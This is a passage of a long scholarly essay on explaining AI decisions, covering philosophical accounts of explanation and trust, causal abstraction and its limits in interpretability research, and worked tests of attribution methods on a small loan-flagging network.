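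Many networks spread a piece of information over so many units that no single unit stands out as its detector. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied networks that read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A network might work out each bracket as it closes, or keep a running total and change signs where the brackets require it. Just after reading the 3, it should hold −1 (2 − 3) in the first case and 6 (5 − 2 + 3) in the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers, small secondary networks, to read such values from the hidden activations. The results fitted the running total better.

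Zednik says this method traces the program that a network carries out. But it gives creators no obvious way to change the system, and researchers can use it to test only for programs they have already thought of.

Zednik concedes that all three methods work relatively well when the variables in a system stand for things that people recognise, and that training may produce variables that do not. In that case, researchers could describe the system mathematically and use the description to predict and alter its behaviour, without saying what its parts represent. Zednik suggests that people who could not follow such a description might rely on an expert witness in court. The applicant would then have an expert's assurance but would still not know how the refusal came about.

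### Values, goals and causes

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) objects that Zednik's scheme leaves out social values. Suppose an algorithm rejects Nora, a competent job candidate, and its inputs include her gender. "You were rejected because you are a woman" might be true and easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh argues that it is not a good explanation, since the system should never have used her gender.

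This seems to confuse the quality of the explanation with the quality of the decision. If Nora's gender did lead to the rejection, she needs to know that, because it gives her grounds to complain. Values determine whether the company may act on the output, but they do not change how the output arose.

Kasirzadeh's account of design is more useful. Besides the effects of particular features, a full explanation would cover the mathematics of the algorithm, the training data, and the choice of features to represent people. The loan network receives only a 0 or a 1 from each record, so an applicant who disputes a mistaken entry at the bureau looks the same as one who concealed a default. Someone who knew every step after the input could still miss that the input leaves out this difference.

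Kasirzadeh also argues that the six roles exclude ethicists, social scientists and policymakers. Any of them who investigate a particular system would count as examiners. But a legislator may want to know whether banks should score people this way at all, and none of the four questions covers that.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, sort people by their goals instead of their social roles. Engineers want to build or improve a system, users want to do something with it, and "affectees" are affected by it without using it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, instead divides people into builders, breakers and consumers of models.

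Zhou and Danks hold that the people affected by a system ("affectees") need to know which changes to the input would have changed the output. An affectee can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y. Users need to know what the system is for and under what conditions it works. Only engineers need to know the internal causal process, and Zhou and Danks thought in 2020 that deep networks almost never allowed them to know it.

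This nearly reverses Zednik's scheme, in which operators need to know the relation between input and output, and applicants need to know how that relation fits the world. Both could be right about the applicant, because the explanation a person needs depends on what they want as well as on their role. An applicant who wants to avoid another flag needs to know that declaring the default would have prevented this one, while one who wants to contest the check needs to know that the bank looks for conflicting records, and can then argue that the bureau made the mistake.

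Zhou and Danks accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps a person reach their goals. The rule "flags files whose records disagree" is wrong for entries of 0.5, but a clerk who only ever enters 0 or 1 can rely on it. Somebody still has to know where the rule fails in order to warn the clerk.

Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defends explanations that omit internal detail by defining a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On this account, a factor explains an outcome if changing it while holding the other causes fixed changes the outcome or its probability. If an applicant rejected by a hiring program would have got the job with better references, the poor references explain the rejection, however the program encodes them.

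Vaassen imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It is fair and more accurate than any alternative, and candidates can ask for a second assessment. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an exchange programme. Vaassen argues that this undermines the student's autonomy, the ability to shape a life through deliberate plans. The student needs patterns that hold across many cases, such as the fact that almost nobody gets a job without a degree, and a list of the nodes that became active would not help.

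An explanation drawn only from inputs and outputs may leave out something crucial or mistake a correlation for a cause, an objection Vaassen takes from the computer scientist Rudin. The smallest change to an input also may not be the easiest one for the person, since some people could find a better-paid job more easily than they could move house. Vaassen replies that every explanation omits details, and that whether these methods work well enough is an empirical question for each use. When a plan takes years, the developer may retrain the system before the student graduates, so the student also needs to know whether the pattern is likely to last, which the present inputs and outputs cannot show.

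### The standard for human decisions

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that demands for transparency hold machines to a higher standard than people. According to Vaassen, they argue that people and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as algorithms. A hiring committee explains a rejection by saying that the references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to describe its members' neural activity. On this view, it would be fair to require a similarly limited explanation from an AI system.

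Such accounts describe what the committee members believed and wanted. Vaassen replies that many people doubt whether current AI systems have beliefs or aims, and that even in people the important patterns may lie outside their beliefs and aims. For example, a committee with an unconscious racial bias may systematically mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names, though no member intends to. Vaassen would avoid a double standard by requiring all decision-makers, human or not, to reveal the factors that reliably change their decisions.

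Zednik replies that these critics overlook the variety of roles, since people other than creators also need some knowledge of a system to fill their roles. There is also a practical difference, because engineers can rerun a network with one input changed or switch off one of its units, but nobody can do this to a committee. Limits on what people can reveal about themselves are therefore a poor reason to settle for equally limited explanations of machines.

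### Evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek treat a computation as an argument that may be too long for anyone to check, but they think scientists can still be justified in relying on one, a position they call computational reliabilism. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes it as the view that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. For evidence, they can draw on verification and validation, robustness tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge, none of which requires anyone to follow the individual steps.

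This suits a loan officer rather well. If 790 of 1,000 past borrowers with risk values near 0.794 defaulted, the officer has good reason to treat the next such score as a warning. A list of hidden activations would be of little use to the officer. Tomsett and colleagues also doubt that information about a system's internals would make much difference to executors who do not operate the system.

The same figures could mislead an examiner. If borrowers born abroad defaulted more often in the bank's records, a system that relied on birthplace might be just as accurate overall. Its accuracy would not reveal the discrimination, and might even seem to justify it.

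A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar cases. Koskinen describes a printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers with excellent results on ordinary photographs report a toaster in almost any scene containing the patch. A defender of computational reliabilism can answer that such attacks are tests of robustness, and that developers can respond to the weakness without fully knowing its cause. But such a test reveals a weakness only if somebody thinks to look for it.

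### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that the right that matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, not an explanation. They base this on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants the free test for an infection he may have. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other people at risk.

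Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it. Patients trust paracetamol although researchers do not fully understand how it works, and an appeal judge usually reviews the reasons in a ruling without trying to discover what really moved the trial judge. Surrogate models, which imitate a complex system near one input, are meant to supply motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to the output, but Babic and colleagues think these models fail to do so. In their view, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney should instead hear why that place is morally acceptable, given the patient's need and chances and the claims of other patients. They apply the same argument to loans.

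One of their own examples shows how much justification depends on knowing the process. It is a transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but puts patients who drive red sports cars at a disadvantage. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always increase trust in it. Yet someone who saw only the resulting queue might never discover the clause about cars that makes the rule unjustifiable. Similarly, balanced outcomes cannot prove that a system kept to a commitment never to consider race, because that commitment concerns the process.

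Babic and colleagues allow a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcomes. For the kidney queue or a loan, it would have to include which facts about people affected the result, but could leave out most of the arithmetic.

### Who can answer for the system

Koskinen rejects computational reliabilism as an account of science because it accounts only for reliance, and science also needs trust. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check, and trust them to be honest and careful. Only someone who can take responsibility can betray that trust, so an instrument cannot. A scientist may still use an instrument without understanding it, provided that someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for an essentially opaque AI application, since even its developers do not fully know how it reaches its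 results.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust but denies that trust requires this much knowledge. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to plaques in the brain and cite long training and an accurate record. But no one, including the radiologist, can be certain that nothing else influenced the diagnosis. If this uncertainty ruled out trust, no scientist could trust another.

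Peters therefore sets five conditions for trusting developers. Their models must be accurate, AI experts must have verified and validated them, and scientists in the field must have helped design them. The developers must also monitor and control the models so that they perform reliably. The post hoc explanations must be understandable, plausible and consistent, and must capture the models' processing faithfully and completely enough.

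In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen insists that a researcher must be able, on request, to explain the criteria behind individual classifications, and that post hoc analyses do not make this possible. Peters answers that developers can test such an analysis, for example by hiding the features it highlights and seeing whether the model performs worse. He adds that trust can come in degrees.

Peters is right that demanding certainty would rule out trusting people too. But accepting the fifth condition means accepting much of Koskinen's argument, because nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's processing without some independent evidence about that processing. How much the developers must know is still in dispute, and Peters leaves scientists and developers to settle this according to what is at stake. A loan officer may be able to rely on a record of accuracy, but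 someone at the bank or its supplier would still need to know enough to answer for cases that the record does not cover.

### A checked proof and a loan score

People can sometimes verify an output without knowing how a system found it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

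Nobody needed to know which of Claude's internal states had led to a particular line of the proof. A lucky guess would have been good enough, because a proof's correctness depends only on its steps. The people who maintain the checking program understand it, so someone can answer for it in the way Koskinen requires.

A risk value of 0.794 comes with no steps to check. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank grants the loan, neither repayment nor default shows that 0.794 was the right figure for that person. Even if the figure is accurate, the bank might be wrong to use it, depending on which facts about the applicant produced it. The small loan network is closer to the mathematical case, since a clerk can confirm a flag by comparing the two records, without knowing about the hidden units.

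## Mathematical results: when a list of steps describes a network

An engineer might explain the loan network by saying that one hidden unit counts defaults and the other checks whether both records show a default. This explanation claims that the network carries out a particular list of steps. But the network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers with zero, so the claim needs a rule that connects the words "count" and "both" to those numbers. If the rule is loose enough, almost any list of steps fits almost any network.

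### Whether a rock runs a program

On the simplest account, a physical system runs a program if somebody can pair the system's states with the program's states so that the program's states occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes the idea of running a program trivial. Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 10 to 11, 12 and then 13 degrees, and a program alternates between two states, A and B. If 10 and 12 stand for A, and 11 and 13 stand for B, the rock has run the program. Any object that changes enough would also count as running it, because a person can choose the pairing afterwards.

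The same trick works on the record of one run of the loan network. For a file where only the bureau lists a default, the network passes through the states (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and 1. Someone could label them "read income", "read rent", "find shortfall" and "flag", and nothing in the record would contradict the labels.

David Chalmers replied that the pairing must also hold for states the system could have passed through but did not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes his further condition that each of the several components of the program's state must have its own part of the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires. The rock's temperature has no such parts. The labels about income and rent also fail, because changing the applicant's rent would change nothing in the network.

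### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand precise enough to test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea from earlier work on causal models to neural networks. The variables are the network's inputs, activations and outputs in the low-level model L, and the steps of a proposed algorithm in the high-level model H. An alignment connects the two models.

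*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment in two parts. The first part divides the variables of L into groups, one for each variable of H, with an optional group for leftover variables. The second part gives each group a map from its values to a value of the matching variable in H. Together these maps form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm.

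An intervention holds some variables at chosen values, whatever the rest of the computation would have made them. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching one on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every permitted i,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

An algorithm describes a network only if two procedures give the same answer. In the first, a person intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, the person translates the intervention into the algorithm's terms and runs the algorithm with it.

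Geiger, Harding and Icard analyze a small network that takes four inputs and reports whether the first two have the same relation ("same" or "different") as the last two. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), as in the alternative loan network. The activation of one unit alone is not enough to determine whether x1 equals x2, but the two activations are equal only when x1 and x2 are equal. The algorithm's variable "first pair match" therefore corresponds to both units together, and its map checks whether their activations are equal.

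Researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and on a source input, then rerun the base input with one internal value replaced by its value from the source run. They do the same with the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the two outputs agree.

When a network spreads information over many units, researchers first rewrite a layer's activations h as new variables φ(h). The alignment map φ must be invertible because, after swapping one of the new variables, they use φ⁻¹ to get back to activations and let the network finish its run. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

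A description can pass the test without including any intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a set of input–output pairs is itself a two-variable causal abstraction of a network. The four-row table of the loan network's files and outputs therefore passes the test.

### Two step lists for one network

At least two lists with intermediate steps also fit the loan network exactly. The first is the engineer's list, y = count − 2·both, where count aligns with h1 and both aligns with h2.

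The second list replaces count with any, which is 1 if at least one record shows a default, and outputs y = any − both. Its alignment is any = h1 − h2 and both = h2. Over the four files, h1 − h2 is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which matches any.

Four files give 16 base–source pairs for each variable, and both lists agree with the network on all of them. They must agree, because h1 equals any + both on the second alignment, and substituting this into h1 − 2·h2 gives any − both. The table shows what happens when the base is (0, 1), which the network normally flags, and the source is (1, 1).

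| Step list | Value taken from (1, 1) | Hidden state after the swap | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and both | count = 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Count and both | both = 1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Any and both | any = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Any and both | both = 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

Each list has a step called "both", but setting it to 1 gives −1 on one list and 0 on the other. On the first list, this changes only h2. On the second, "any" must stay at 1, so h1 has to increase along with h2. The alignment determines which operation on the network "both" refers to, and without it a claim about what would happen "if both were 1" has no definite meaning.

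In the top row, *count* is 2 and *both* is 0, so two records show a default but it is false that both do. No file produces this state. The four files produce only three of the six possible combinations of *count* and *both*, and three of the four possible combinations of *any* and *both*.

Testing impossible states can expose a wrong alignment. Suppose an engineer pairs the variable any with h1 alone, reading it as 1 whenever h1 is at least 1. The second list agrees with the network on only 10 of the 16 pairs for each variable, or 62.5%. All six failures occur in states that no file produces, so an engineer who left those states out would give the wrong alignment a perfect score.

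Such states can also arise when part of the network breaks. If h2 is stuck at zero, a file with two defaults produces the state (2, 0), for which the first list correctly gives 2. The second list cannot describe this state, because its variable *any* would have to be 2 but can only be 0 or 1. An engineer repairing the network therefore has reason to prefer the first list, even though the second is at least as easy for a clerk to follow.

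### Any algorithm for any network

The second list's alignment only subtracts one activation from another, but the definition allows much stranger maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be anything at all, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The interventions in their theorem use only values that come from actual runs or from earlier swaps. The proof needs five assumptions:

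- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

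The loan network violates the second assumption because the files (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state, (1, 0). This rules out some false lists, such as "first = x1; flag the file if first differs from x2". If the value of first is taken from the file (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), the list compares 1 with 1 and outputs 0. In the network, the two files have identical hidden activations, so swapping those activations leaves the output at 1. No map of the hidden layer can make the list match the network.

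Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit, h3 = x1, and gives it an output weight of 0. The unit doesn't affect any output, but each of the four files now has a different hidden state, which is enough for the method in the proof to make the false list pass.

Number the four hidden states from 1 to 4, and let φ turn state k into the triple (k, k, k), so that each new variable alone identifies the file. Let the first new variable stand for *first*. Swapping it from source s into a different base b gives (s, b, b), a combination that no file produces. The inverse map must turn this triple into activations, but the definition does not specify which, so whoever builds the map can choose activations that lead to the output the list requires. For the source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1), that output is 0, and the activations (0, 0, 5) give it, since h1 − 2·h2 is then 0. Each of the twelve such triples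 can have its own activations because h3 does not affect the output.

The false list now has a perfect score, but the network never compares x1 with x2. The correct answers come from a table of twelve entries inside the map. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Unused activations always remain, because even an infinite list of inputs has fewer items than there are real numbers.

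Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if the arithmetic has unlimited precision. Real computers round numbers, so the theorem describes an idealised machine. It guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and experiments are needed to show whether anyone could find one.

### Scores on untrained networks

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks of varying power as alignment maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were either both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that compares the vectors in each pair and then compares the results fell sharply in the network's third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm scored nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed the pattern that could suggest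 where in the network the comparisons take place. With the most powerful maps, it scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

The other task used Pythia, a family of language models built for research. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name accordingly. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment scores from the start of training.

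The problem also occurs in untrained models, which the theorem does not cover because they do not satisfy its fifth assumption. A high score after training a powerful map is very weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

Two results are more encouraging. Scores were low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. In the first task, an algorithm that only copies the first vector never scored much above 50%, even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited size.

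### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. The next layer's units also take weighted sums, so they can use information in this form directly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier researchers could not align the same-or-different algorithm with groups of individual units in a trained network, but succeeded after rotating the activations, which is a linear operation. In the Pythia experiment, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but admitted they could not justify the intuition formally.

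Allowing only linear maps may hide some real steps. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, which no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because a linear map may miss such information while an unrestricted one can fit almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, so it is uncertain how much the restriction hides in practice. The restriction also permits both of the loan network's lists, since h1 and h1 − h2 are both linear.

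Researchers can instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which would count against the table of twelve entries. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who use probes (also called diagnostic classifiers) had the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network has not. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, and penalising long descriptions, but never agreed on a solution. Comparing the map's score on the trained network with its score on an untrained copy would at least show how much of the score the map can achieve on its own.

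### Linear maps that mislead

Linear maps can also produce false alignments. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender but, like h3, affects nothing. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. If a researcher swaps in the value from a sentence about a woman, the model writes "are" after "the man", as though it chose verbs by gender.

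Their theorem states when this is possible. One direction in the activations must separate two classes of input, with each class at least d from the dividing line and a spread of at most r within each class. Another direction must control the output, which changes beyond a threshold s on either side of zero. Let m be the furthest any input lies from zero along that second direction, and g the smallest distance between any input and a threshold. A misleading linear map exists if

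g / r > (m + s) / 2d.

The map must stretch the difference between the classes, which is at least 2d, enough to move any input past the far threshold, which can be up to m + s away. This also magnifies differences within a class, which must stay smaller than g so that they do not change the output. The condition does not require the network to connect the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

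They found a plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The model might carry a 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9, as children learn to do. If so, copying the carry value of 0 from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not produce this change reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions did.

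An interchange intervention shows that changing a value is enough to change the output. To test whether the network depends on the value, the researchers then deleted those two dimensions from the layer. The model's accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The model seems to need very little of what the map had found, but networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is not fully conclusive.

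Researchers disagree about whether such alignments are mistakes. Makelov and colleagues described similar cases as illusions in 2024, and Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that have no effect on the output in normal runs. This is a fair defence if the goal is only to control the output, but an alignment through unused dimensions gives the wrong explanation of how the model added 27 and 64.

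### How many explanations fit one network

Flagging files with exactly one default is an instance of "exclusive or", a standard logical operation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute it and kept them small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two strategies that researchers use. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its components. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits.

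In a network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 interpretations of it as a set of logic gates. Starting from only two algorithms, they also found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

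As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four operations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

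These totals include both serious and minor disagreements. The same algorithm in two sets of units counts as two explanations, though an applicant would hardly care about the difference. A false explanation also has few chances to fail on a task with two binary inputs. Language models process far more varied inputs, which may rule out many candidate explanations, but Méloux and colleagues reply that somebody would have to demonstrate this.

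They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The loan network's two lists are similarly related, since one list and its alignment are enough to derive the other with a line of algebra. The list that compares first with x2 is a competing explanation, because it implies a comparison that the network never makes. Several correct explanations are harmless if they can be translated into one another, but they are a problem if they imply different effects for the same change to the network.

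Méloux and colleagues think that choosing the simplest explanation would not solve this, because rejecting an explanation for having one extra component seems arbitrary. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. This would help with the modified loan network, where an engineer who had to account for h3 would find that it has no effect on the output and that an alignment depending on it cannot be right.

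### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, but still hold that a system runs an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some map. They think a good explanation must meet a further standard. Their example is a circuit for the same-or-different task that checks whether the first two inputs match, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no separate step for comparing the second pair, but a person can work out that comparison from the first one and the final answer, because the answer depends on whether the two comparisons agree.

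By their definition, the circuit therefore runs the algorithm that compares each pair in turn. Anyone who knows the map can control the circuit through the algorithm's variables, although changing one variable may require replacing two of the circuit's parts. They concede that many people would deny that the circuit really works this way, and attribute this to a sense that the algorithm explains the circuit badly.

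They argue that a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it when arrows replace the faces. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

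The map that assigns serial numbers to the loan files fails this standard, as it should, because it has no entry for a file with 0.5 in both fields and so predicts nothing. The first list, with *both* written as max(0, *count* − 1), correctly gives 1 for that file. The low scores on sentences with unfamiliar names also support the standard.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are less convincing when they play down the theorem by saying that even multilayered networks could not learn the maps it proves exist. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first vector, but Sutter and colleagues had little difficulty learning maps for several other algorithms, including on networks that had learned nothing.

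### Parts that must add up

A different approach starts with the parts of the network instead of a proposed algorithm. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a wiring diagram and the function that each part computes. It calls the wiring the syntax and the functions the semantics.

Gauderis and colleagues require a part's label to be the same whether a person chooses it from the part's place in the wiring or by examining the part's function. In their notation, I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧, where ⟦·⟧ takes a part to its function, I_C labels functions and I_S labels parts of the diagram. A unit therefore cannot be labeled the "default counter" just because a counter would be useful at its position; its function must also fit that label.

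The labels must also be informative. "A mathematical function" is a true label for every part of a network, but it explains nothing. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that a reader be able to reconstruct each part's function from its label, to within a chosen margin of error. The reader would then be able to combine these functions to recover the behaviour of the whole network.

Among the explanations that meet these conditions, the preferred one has the shortest description. The description has two parts. The first covers the wiring and the functions, and the second relates those functions to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting a network in simpler components improves the explanation only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second.

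This gives a reason to reject the map of serial numbers, since its description needs a separate entry for every swap. It does not settle the choice between the loan network's two lists, because the second measure depends on the reader, and a person who thinks in yes-or-no facts may find "any" easier than "count". Gauderis and colleagues also hope that compression will produce readable parts. This hope, unlike their formal results, relies on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system.

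The approach is compatible with causal abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many existing definitions of causal abstraction as special cases of a single compositional definition. Researchers could use compression to find promising parts, then intervene to test the algorithms those parts suggest.

### What must accompany the steps

An explanation must therefore include the list of steps, the alignment that gives the steps their meaning, and a record of the tests that the list and alignment passed together. For the loan network's second list, this takes only a few lines.

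| What to state | The list with any and both |
|---|---|
| Steps | any = 1 if at least one record shows a default; both = 1 if both do; y = any − both |
| Alignment | any = h1 − h2 and both = h2, worked out by hand |
| Interchange interventions | Agreement on all 16 pairs for each variable, one of which produces a state that no file does |
| Removal | With h2 held at zero, the network outputs 2 for a file with two defaults, so it needs h2 |
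| Limits | Entries of 0 or 1 only; does not cover a fault in a single unit |

For a language model, nobody can test every input or work out the alignment by hand. An explanation would also have to state what kind of map the researchers allowed, how they trained it, and which other algorithms they tried. It should report the score on inputs unlike those used in training and the score from the same procedure on a model with random weights.

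## Controlled tests of methods that explain one part of the processing

Few of the explanations people receive list the steps of the processing, let alone match them to a network's activations. The common methods cover only one part of the processing. Feature attribution methods, such as heatmaps, surrogate models and Shapley values, score each part of the input for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A probe tests whether the internal states contain a given piece of information. Most of these methods date from the 2010s, and researchers have studied their defects as a separate subject since about 2018.

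The loan network, which flags files whose two records disagree, is small enough that nearly all of these methods can be tried on it by hand. The file (1, 1), which records two defaults, is a good test. The network outputs 0 and does not flag it, although either default alone would have led to a flag.

### Heatmaps

A gradient heatmap shows how steeply the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. At (1, 1), a small rise in either record raises h1 and h2 equally, so the output, h1 − 2·h2, changes by 1 − 2 = −1 times the rise. The gradient is therefore −1 for both records. It correctly predicts an output of 1 if one default is removed, but it predicts 2 if both are removed, when the network would output 0.

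Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. A network that is already close to its maximum output may hardly respond to small changes, so its gradient can be near zero even for the features that decided the matter. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input b, such as a black image, and averaging the slopes on the straight path from b to the actual input x:

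IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loan network's slope is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second. Both records score 0.

Guided backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero as it works back through the ReLU units. The output falls as h2 rises, so the method drops h2. Only the route through h1 is left, and each record scores 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. Each unit passes its score back to everything that fed into it, in proportion to the contributions. For (1, 1), h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes −2. The 2 splits evenly between the records. The activation of h2 is 1 + 1 − 1, where the −1 is the bias, so its −2 becomes −2 for each record and 2 for the bias. Each record therefore gets a total of −1, and the bias gets 2. These scores depend on how the method handles division by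 the output, which is 0 here. A common version adds a small constant to the divisor, which makes every score 0.

### Shapley values and surrogate models

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. To apply them to a model, a program switches the features one at a time from a baseline to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. From the baseline (0, 0), the first default raises the loan network's output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Each default comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

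The result depends on the baseline. SHAP, a popular 2017 method that approximates Shapley values, usually compares an input with a set of training examples. If that set contained each of the four loan files once, both records would score −0.25.

LIME, a method from 2016, builds a surrogate model. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes the procedure. A program makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original model on each copy, then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input. The formula's slopes serve as the scores.

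A linear formula fitted equally to all four loan files has slopes of 0 and an intercept of 0.5, so it gives 0.5 for every file and is wrong by 0.5 each time. If a copy's weight is divided by three for each record changed, both slopes become −0.5. With more weight on the nearest copies, the slopes approach −1. A user who does not know the weighting cannot tell whether a slope of 0 comes from the network or from the weighting.

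### Counterfactual explanations

A true counterfactual explanation for (1, 1) would be that the network passed this file but would have flagged it if the applicant had declared no default, or if the bureau had listed none. Unlike the scores, this explanation needs no baseline or weighting, and an applicant can check it by running the network twice.

It omits the file (0, 0), which the network also passes, so a reader could easily conclude that a default protects an applicant from a flag. Adding that file would complete the table of four, and a reader could then work out the rule. But a complete table for a network with thirty yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion rows.

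| Method applied to (1, 1) | Declared default | Bureau default | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | −1 | The effect of removing both defaults |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | That either change alone leads to a flag |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | Everything that h2 does |
| Relevance propagation | −1 | −1 | How the two records combine |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | That each default raises the output in one order and lowers it in the other |
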